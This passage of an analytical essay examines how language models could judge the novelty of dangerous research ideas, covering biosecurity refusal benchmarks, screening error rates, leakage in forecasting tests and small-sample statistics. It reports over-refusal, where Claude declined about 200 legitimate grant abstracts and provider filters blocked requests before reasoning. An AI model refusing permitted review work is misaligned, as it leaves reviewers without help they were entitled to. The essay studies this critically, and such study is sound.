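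OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that nuclear and radiological threats do not yet meet the company's criteria for full tracking and places them in a separate category for further research. These threats are clearly severe, so they probably fail one of the other criteria, possibly novelty.

The threshold for cyberattacks is more concrete. OpenAI rates a model as Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. A model given only a general goal also qualifies if it can devise and carry out "novel strategies" against such targets. Evaluators can test the first ability by checking whether the attacks work. They can also check whether a strategy works, but whether it is novel is a matter of opinion. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

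A chatbot makes a rougher judgment of novelty whenever it answers a risky question on the grounds that the answer is in any textbook. Public availability alone is a weak reason to answer. Atanda and colleagues describe how al-Qaeda set up a rudimentary weapons laboratory with guidance from published journal articles. Al-Qaeda still had to find those articles, pick out the useful ones and understand them, and a model can help with all three.

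### What screening tests measure

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of how models handle dangerous biology, with 542 prompts written by 15 specialists. Models should refuse 249 of the prompts for everyone, answer 149 only for verified researchers, and answer the other 144, which are harmless, for anyone. The specialists sorted the prompts by risk, so a model could get a perfect score without knowing which information was new. The prompts reserved for verified researchers reflect who should have the knowledge rather than who lacks it, since a verified researcher is more likely than a member of the public to know the answer already.

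*Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute et al., 2026) tested models on biological research tasks. Most refusals came from filters that the provider applied before the model began to reason. These filters block a request before the model can assess whether the information is new or who already has it. Models with room to reason showed some potential to identify more of the real threats. Neither this test nor BioTIER measures novelty separately from hazard.

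Refusals can also obstruct legitimate reviewers. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects*, a 2026 study of Japanese research grants, used Claude to summarise 49,683 abstracts. Claude declined about 200 of them (0.4%) because they concerned viruses or other material with potential for misuse, and these are the abstracts a disclosure reviewer would want help with. Providers could give verified reviewers wider access, as is already assumed for researchers in BioTIER's middle group.

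A model that screens every paper will raise many false alarms because dangerous papers are rare. Medical researchers had the same problem when they used models to pick out relevant studies, as *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (2024) reports. In a sample of 800 records, the models found at best 100% of the relevant studies, and at best 93% of their selections were relevant. Across all 119,691 records, they found 76% to 100% of the relevant studies, but only 0.4% to 9.6% of their selections were relevant.

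Suppose a model had screened the 74,000 biology submissions to the publisher of *Nature*, caught all 28 that the publisher identified as open to misuse, and wrongly flagged just 1% of the rest. It would have flagged 768 papers, and fewer than 4% of them would have been real concerns. Human reviewers would have had far fewer papers to read, but after dozens of false alarms they might have started dismissing the real concerns. Newer models may be more precise than those of 2024, but the rarity of dangerous papers will remain a problem.

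### Should models help with disclosure reviews?

Models can search more widely than any one reviewer, as they did with the Erdős problems. One good match would show that a dangerous idea is already documented, but not who knows about it.

A model could also save time by doing a first literature check in minutes. The new American review body should normally reach its recommendation within 90 days. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the funder La Caixa already uses models to identify and reject grant proposals that are unlikely to succeed, and people quickly review the proposals to catch mistakes. On 4,000 social science proposals, human reviewers' scores had a correlation of only 0.2, lower than in the conference reviews.

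La Caixa's models judge quality, though, where the serious mistake is to reject a good proposal, while in a disclosure review it is to clear a dangerous paper. People would therefore also have to check some of the papers that the model rated safe. Under the 2026 policy, the national body may similarly audit up to 25% of researchers' declarations that their projects are not dangerous. Even at 25%, a random audit would catch any one wrong declaration only a quarter of the time.

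A model could also reduce the number of people who learn of the idea. Under the 2026 policy, an institution's committee has at least five members, and the national body includes experts from more than a dozen fields. If 20 people read about an idea and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. If a model's help cut the readers to five, that chance would fall to about 5%.

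A review with fewer readers also has less knowledge to draw on. The U.S. Government's 2024 guidance recommended groups with varied backgrounds, partly because their members can notice each other's biases. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, Esvelt recalls consulting experts from several fields before he and his colleagues described a way to spread engineered genes through wild populations. The experts needed several kinds of knowledge to reach their shared conclusion that the method would be hard to misuse, because it spreads slowly and is easy to detect and reverse.

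The most obvious objection to using a model is confidentiality, because a commercial provider may keep a record of the idea, which could leak. In the example with five readers, if the provider added a 3% chance of a leak, the total risk would rise from about 5% to 8%. It would exceed the risk with 20 readers only if the provider added more than about 14%. An organisation can also avoid the provider by running an open-weight model on its own computers, though that model may be weaker.

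Literature searches are harder to keep private, because the queries can reveal the idea even if the model runs locally. Esvelt suggests a way to keep orders for manufactured DNA private while checking them for hazards. Companies would convert short pieces of each order into scrambled codes and compare them with codes for hazardous sequences. This method relies on exact matches, so it would miss an idea written in completely different words, which would produce unrelated codes. Searching a downloaded copy of the literature is more practical, although the copy will lack the newest papers.

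A small change to the instructions can also reverse a model's verdict. Human reviewers disagree too, but a second reviewer usually reveals the disagreement, while a single confident answer from a model hides its instability. Asking the model several times in different words would expose some of this instability. Reviewers should give conflicting answers little weight, and even answers that agree may all be wrong in the same way.

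Because a model's answer can change with the wording of the question, a finder who wants to publish could keep rewording it until the model calls the idea well known, then show the reviewers only that answer. An organisation can guard against this by fixing the questions in advance and keeping every answer. Reviewers could also write down their own estimates before they see the model's. Asking the model for earlier papers rather than a verdict would be safer still, although reviewers would have nothing to check if it found none.

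## How could a model's judgment of a dangerous idea's novelty be tested?

Testing how well a model judges novelty requires ideas whose novelty is already known. Nobody has a good collection of dangerous ideas like this, so researchers test models on ordinary science. They get the right answers from experts, from changes they make to the literature, or from what scientists publish later. These tests measure different things, and a model that does well on one may be no use to someone who has found an idea and wants to know how soon others would reach it.

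### Labels from experts

Tests most often treat the opinion of reviewers who agree with each other as the right answer. These opinions mix documented novelty, obviousness and quality. Sternlicht and colleagues took their labels from conference reviews published after the training cutoffs of the six main models they used as judges. A model's training data might have included an early version of a paper, but it could not have included the reviewers' verdict. Researchers can repeat this each year with any conference that publishes its reviews. Collecting new expert opinions takes longer, and the professor who checked 30 of the study's pairs needed about five hours.

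A judge can agree with experts for the wrong reasons. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* describes a system in which a model reads a paper and a summary of similar earlier work, then rates the paper's novelty. On papers whose reviewers agreed, its ratings correlated at 0.69 with the reviewers' scores for technical novelty. Liu and Zhai then replaced each summary with one from another paper chosen at random, and the correlation was still 0.68. The system apparently based its ratings on the title and abstract and ignored the earlier work.

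Publication dates are an easier source of labels. In *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (2025), Wang, Cui and colleagues labelled recent papers from leading venues as novel and older, highly cited papers as not novel. In their computer science set, all 80 novel papers dated from 2024 or 2025 and the other 99 from 2020 or earlier, so a judge could get every case right by recognising current vocabulary. Their mixed set took its novel papers from medicine and the rest from computer science, where telling the two subjects apart would be enough to do the same. A paper's recency is a poor measure of whether its idea was new when it appeared.

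### Changing the earlier literature

Liu and Zhai's own test doesn't require labels. They score a paper's novelty against a collection of earlier work, change the collection, and check whether the new score moves in the expected direction. Adding a copy of the paper to the collection should lower the score, while replacing the collection with papers from an unrelated field should raise it. Moving the collection forward in time should also lower the score, because later work tends to incorporate what the paper contributed.

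The test covered papers from ten areas of AI research. The table gives the share of papers for which each of three systems changed its novelty judgment in the right direction. The first system only measures how close in meaning the nearest earlier paper is. The second, tested in three areas, is a model that reads the papers it finds. The third is the model that receives a summary.

| Change to the collection | Nearest paper | Model that reads papers | Model with a summary |
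|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy | 100% | 70% | 28% |
| Add a reworded copy | 99% | 73% | 26% |
| Spread a quarter of the paper's claims over other papers | 66% | 50% | 24% |
| Switch to a distant field | 100% | 89% | 29% |
| Replace the newest earlier papers with later ones | 42% | 40% | 17% |

The simplest system did best, but none of the systems tested reliably passed the test in the last row. Another system, OpenNovelty, writes an assessment and cites earlier papers as evidence. It identified every exact copy and more than three-quarters of the papers whose claims were spread across other papers, and it raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered cases.

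Success on artificial changes did not carry over well to real ones. Liu and Zhai found 197 cases in which a reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. When they added that work to the collection, the nearest-paper score moved in the right direction only 25% of the time. The score changes only if the added work is closer to the paper than anything else in the collection, and the work that reviewers named typically ranked eighth in closeness.

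One test checks whether a judge rates a paper as less novel when a single earlier paper contains all its claims than when they are scattered across many, as it should. The test resembles the horsepox dispute, in which critics objected that the authors had put all the steps in one place. NovaScore, a system that checks each claim separately, gave the lower score to the paper with a single source only 35% of the time. A judge that works this way could easily conclude that a paper full of familiar steps contains nothing new.

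All these tests measure documented novelty and leave out obviousness and lead time. Researchers also can't remove papers from a model's memory, so a model acting as judge may still be influenced by papers that were removed from the collection. Liu and Zhai say a judge could pass every test and still judge poorly.

### Checking whether a verdict survives rewording

Another way to test a model without labels is to ask it the same question in different words and check whether its verdict stays the same. This measures reliability, which a model needs to judge novelty.

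Sternlicht and colleagues point out that a model that reverses its verdict has made a mistake, even if nobody knows the right label. When they rewrote every idea as a short plan, some changes to the question reversed more than two-thirds of the verdicts.

Repeating the question in the same words does not reveal this problem. Sternlicht and colleagues normally called a judge three times for a single idea, or six times for a pair (three in each order), and took the majority verdict. Majority voting averages out random variation but keeps any error the wording causes. The vote can also end in a tie. Under some versions of the question, Claude Opus 4.6 tied on 35% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on more than half, so a published accuracy depends partly on how the researchers count ties.

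A rewording test can rule out a bad judge but can't show that a judge is good, because a judge that calls every idea new would pass perfectly, since its answer would never change.

### Predicting what scientists publish next

Time-split tests come closest to measuring lead time. Researchers pick a date, give a model only information that was public by then, and compare its output with what was published afterwards.

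Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, gave models a research question from a 2025 paper, together with up to five earlier papers that had probably inspired it. The models wrote proposals, and another model scored how closely each proposal matched the most similar papers of 2025. Training on 2024 papers raised the largest model's average score from 63.0 to 69.7.

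A high score is a sign that an idea was obvious, since it means that other people soon did something similar. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the score favours mainstream work and can penalise an original proposal that nobody pursued. Before training, the largest model scored 62.6 with the research question alone and 51.3 with the earlier papers alone. Most of the help came from the question, which the researchers had extracted from the later paper. A test that supplies the question would therefore make many idea hazards look easier to reach than they are.

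Matching ideas to later papers also favours vague ideas. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models read the recent literature on a topic and forecast five ideas, then looked for matches in papers from about the next four months. The test covered 52 topics and 12 starting dates. When both models used the same method of summarising the literature, at least one idea matched in 95% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and in 76% for GPT-4.1. A separate assessment, made without knowledge of the outcomes, rated the small model's forecasts as broader. The small model sometimes kept its lead under stricter matching, so it may also have forecast somewhat better. An idea without a match may still appear later or in another field.

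Some tests cover a longer period. In *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a system generates questions from a fixed body of literature, and the score depends on what the field did over the next five years.

A disclosure reviewer already has the idea and wants to know when others will reach it. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) study a similar question in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 and asked six models whether each would happen by a given date, how it would happen, and when. They also included altered versions of these advances, which did not happen.

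GPT-5.4 chose the right technical approach from four options 79% of the time for advances made after its training data ended. But no model was right more than 53% of the time about whether an advance would happen, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%. GPT-5.4's predicted dates were on average 9.5 months too late, and only 15% fell within three months of the true date. GPT-4o's predicted dates averaged almost three years too late.

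If models overestimate lead times like this for dangerous ideas, they will tend to recommend too much secrecy. But part of the error probably comes from the test, which can include only advances that have already happened. Suppose 100 ideas will arrive evenly over ten years, and a forecaster who can't tell them apart predicts five years for each, which is right on average. After two years, only the 20 earliest ideas have arrived, with an average wait of one year, so the predictions look four years too late on average.

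These tests also measure the time until somebody first publishes an advance, but a finder needs to know how long a second person would take to reach the same idea if the finder stayed silent. If the idea is dangerous, the second person might not publish it either.

### When the answer leaks

A time-split test works only if the model has no information from after the chosen date. Otherwise, the model may recall the answer while appearing to predict it, a problem researchers call leakage.

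*HindSight* (2026) compared a model's ideas with papers from the 30 months after June 2023, but the model's training data ran to December 2023. The model could therefore have been trained on papers from the first six months of the period it was supposed to predict. *HindSight* describes this six-month gap as a safety margin, but a safety margin would require the training data to end before the period began.

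*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) suggests how much recall can inflate a score. A fairly small open-weight model read about scientific disputes and had to say which of two explanations was the real reinterpretation. One dispute was over whether strange crystals were a new kind of matter or ordinary crystals grown together. The model was right 87% of the time when the text gave the real names and 48% when the researchers had replaced them; chance would give 50%. The test used only five disputes, two of them invented. In one of the real ones, about Einstein and Lorentz, replacing the names made no difference.

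*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) reports that leading models still reveal later facts when told to answer as of an earlier date, so that instruction is not enough. Choosing events from after the model's stated training cutoff is safer, but those dates are approximate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When told that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the correct day of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that month, though it may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. A model's release date is a firmer limit, provided nobody has updated its instructions since.

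If the judge can search the web, it can also find later information, even when the search is limited by date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took 393 forecasting questions with known answers and searched Google for pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. Some pages had been updated after publication, and others showed recent headlines in a sidebar. On 93 questions, a model that received only pages without leaks had a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than always answering 50%. With pages that leaked strongly, its score improved to 0.11.

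A page can reveal an answer by what it omits. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war let the model infer that none had broken out by 2024. The order of search results can also reveal later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018 and found the city's virology institute near the top, although it became famous only with the pandemic.

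The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will discover alien life before 2040. Anyone who knows that the traveller can already mark the answer should say yes, because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2040. Similarly, if researchers build a test entirely from ideas that somebody has since rediscovered, a judge that always predicts rediscovery will be right every time.

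Leakage does not always matter much. *PreScience* (2026) compared how well three models predicted the content of papers from the month before and the month after their training cutoffs. Two did slightly worse on the later papers and one did slightly better. Recalling a particular abstract is probably harder than recalling a famous event. Researchers can also look for leaks in individual answers. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) did this by splitting a model's reasoning into separate claims and checking when each became known.

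### Models that have read only old text

The most thorough way to prevent leakage is to train a model only on text written up to the chosen date. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes 13 such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2025, trained from scratch on papers, patents and web text. These models represent the meaning of a text as numbers, so they could help measure how far an idea was from the literature of its time, but they can't write solutions to problems.

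In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a text-generating model trained on English text from before 1931. They suggest testing whether such a model can come up with later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the theoretical computer Alan Turing described in 1936. If it could do so from what was public, that would be direct evidence of how obvious the invention was.

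Later facts also get into collections of old texts through misdated documents and modern introductions and footnotes. Talkie had picked up some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Training it to hold a conversation added more modern influence, because the researchers used a current Claude model to rate its answers.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to prevent both problems. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from their texts. They also used passages from old documents to train the model to answer questions, allowing only words from the source and a short list of common ones. To check the result, they measured how surprising descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 were to the model. This measure rose for events after 1913, while it stayed fairly flat for a modern model.

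The main weakness of these models is that they aren't very capable. On a set of hard school science questions, Luo and colleagues' model got 28% right and talkie 36%, compared with 52% for a modern model smaller than either. If a model like this fails to come up with an invention, the invention may have been hard or the model may just be weak. A success would be more informative, as long as nothing about the invention had leaked into the training data.

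### Harmless subjects as stand-ins

Researchers can test some parts of the judgment on subjects where the right answers are public. Each suits a different sense of novelty.

Repeat discoveries of software flaws are the best substitute for lead time because the reports have dates. For example, a judge could estimate the chance that a flaw will be reported again within a month, and a Brier score could measure the accuracy of those estimates. But the records contain little about flaws that stay secret for years. Published flaws also end up in training data, so recent ones are more useful.

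Declassified work can show how long a secret lasted before outsiders reached the same idea, as with the British invention of public-key cryptography. In these cases the first group stayed silent, which is rare in ordinary science. But the known cases are few and famous, so a model can recall when outsiders reached the idea rather than predict it.

Mathematics is the best field for tests that use documented novelty, because specialists can check the answer. Researchers still need to search the literature first, since the Erdős problems show that a problem labelled "open" may already have been solved. Mathematicians normally want to publish and get credit, but people who find a dangerous idea may not.

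None of these subjects shows what an untrained person would think of. A model that succeeds on them may still fail on hazards, because getting better at telling new ideas from known ones in one field may not carry over to another.

### What makes hazards harder to test

The historical disputes provide only about ten well-documented cases. A larger collection of unpublished dangerous ideas would itself be dangerous, and using it would expose the ideas to whoever ran the test or kept records of the model's answers.

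A test may count an idea as new when other people already have it in secret. If a judge had said in 1980 that somebody probably invented public-key cryptography before the Americans did, researchers would have marked that answer wrong until 1997, when the earlier secret work became public. A similar error could last much longer if a weapons programme never opens its archives.

When people keep dangerous ideas secret, those ideas look harder to reach than they are. Suppose five people find an idea within three years, and all of them recognise the danger and tell nobody. The record would show no rediscovery, so a judge that predicted none would score well on the test. If the idea were harmless, at least some of the five would normally have published it.

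Disclosing an idea also affects how soon others get it. If finders follow the judge's advice, its mistakes may look like successes. A finder who is wrongly told that an idea is well known publishes it, which soon makes it well known. If the judge wrongly predicts that others will take a long time to find the idea, the finder stays silent, and any later finders who also stay silent leave no evidence against the prediction.

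### How much 20 cases can show

Suppose researchers do assemble 20 dangerous ideas that were truly new, and a judge recognises 16 of them. Its success rate is 80%, but another 20 ideas could easily have given a different figure. A standard formula for the 95% interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of cases and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 20, the interval runs from about 58% to 92%. At the lower end, the judge would miss about four new ideas in ten, and at the upper end fewer than one.

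With 160 correct out of 200, the interval would shrink to about 74% to 85%. But if only one idea in ten is new, researchers would have to collect about 2,000 ideas to find 200 new ones. The formula also assumes the cases are independent. Several papers on related viruses would provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated papers, since a judge that is wrong about one may be wrong about the others for the same reason.

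### Why one accuracy figure misleads

In the earlier example, one idea in ten was new, and the judge was right 80% of the time on both new and known ideas. Out of 100 ideas, this judge marks 26 as new, but only 8 of those are new. It marks the other 74 as known, though 2 of them are new.

In most disclosure reviews, those two are the more serious mistakes. If reviewers think a dangerous new idea is already known, they may let the finder publish it, and nobody can take it back. Mistaking a known idea for a new one delays useful work and may keep defenders uninformed, but reviewers can usually correct that later. Needless secrecy can do more harm, though, when attackers probably have the idea already and a good defence is available.

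Accuracy treats missing a new idea and marking a known idea as new as equally bad. The table compares the judge above with a more reluctant one and with two that each give the same answer every time. Its last column uses an invented weighting, in which missing a new idea is 20 times as bad as marking a known idea as new.

| Judge | New ideas missed, of 10 | Known ideas marked new, of 90 | Accuracy | Weighted cost |
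|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time on both kinds | 2 | 18 | 80% | 58 |
| Reluctant to call anything new | 8 | 2 | 90% | 162 |
| Always answers "known" | 10 | 0 | 90% | 200 |
| Always answers "new" | 0 | 90 | 10% | 90 |

The judge with 80% accuracy does far less harm than either judge with 90%. It does less harm than the reluctant judge whenever missing a new idea is more than about 2.7 times as bad as calling a known idea new. If missing a new idea is more than 36 times as bad, reviewers would do better to treat every idea as new than to follow any judge in the table.
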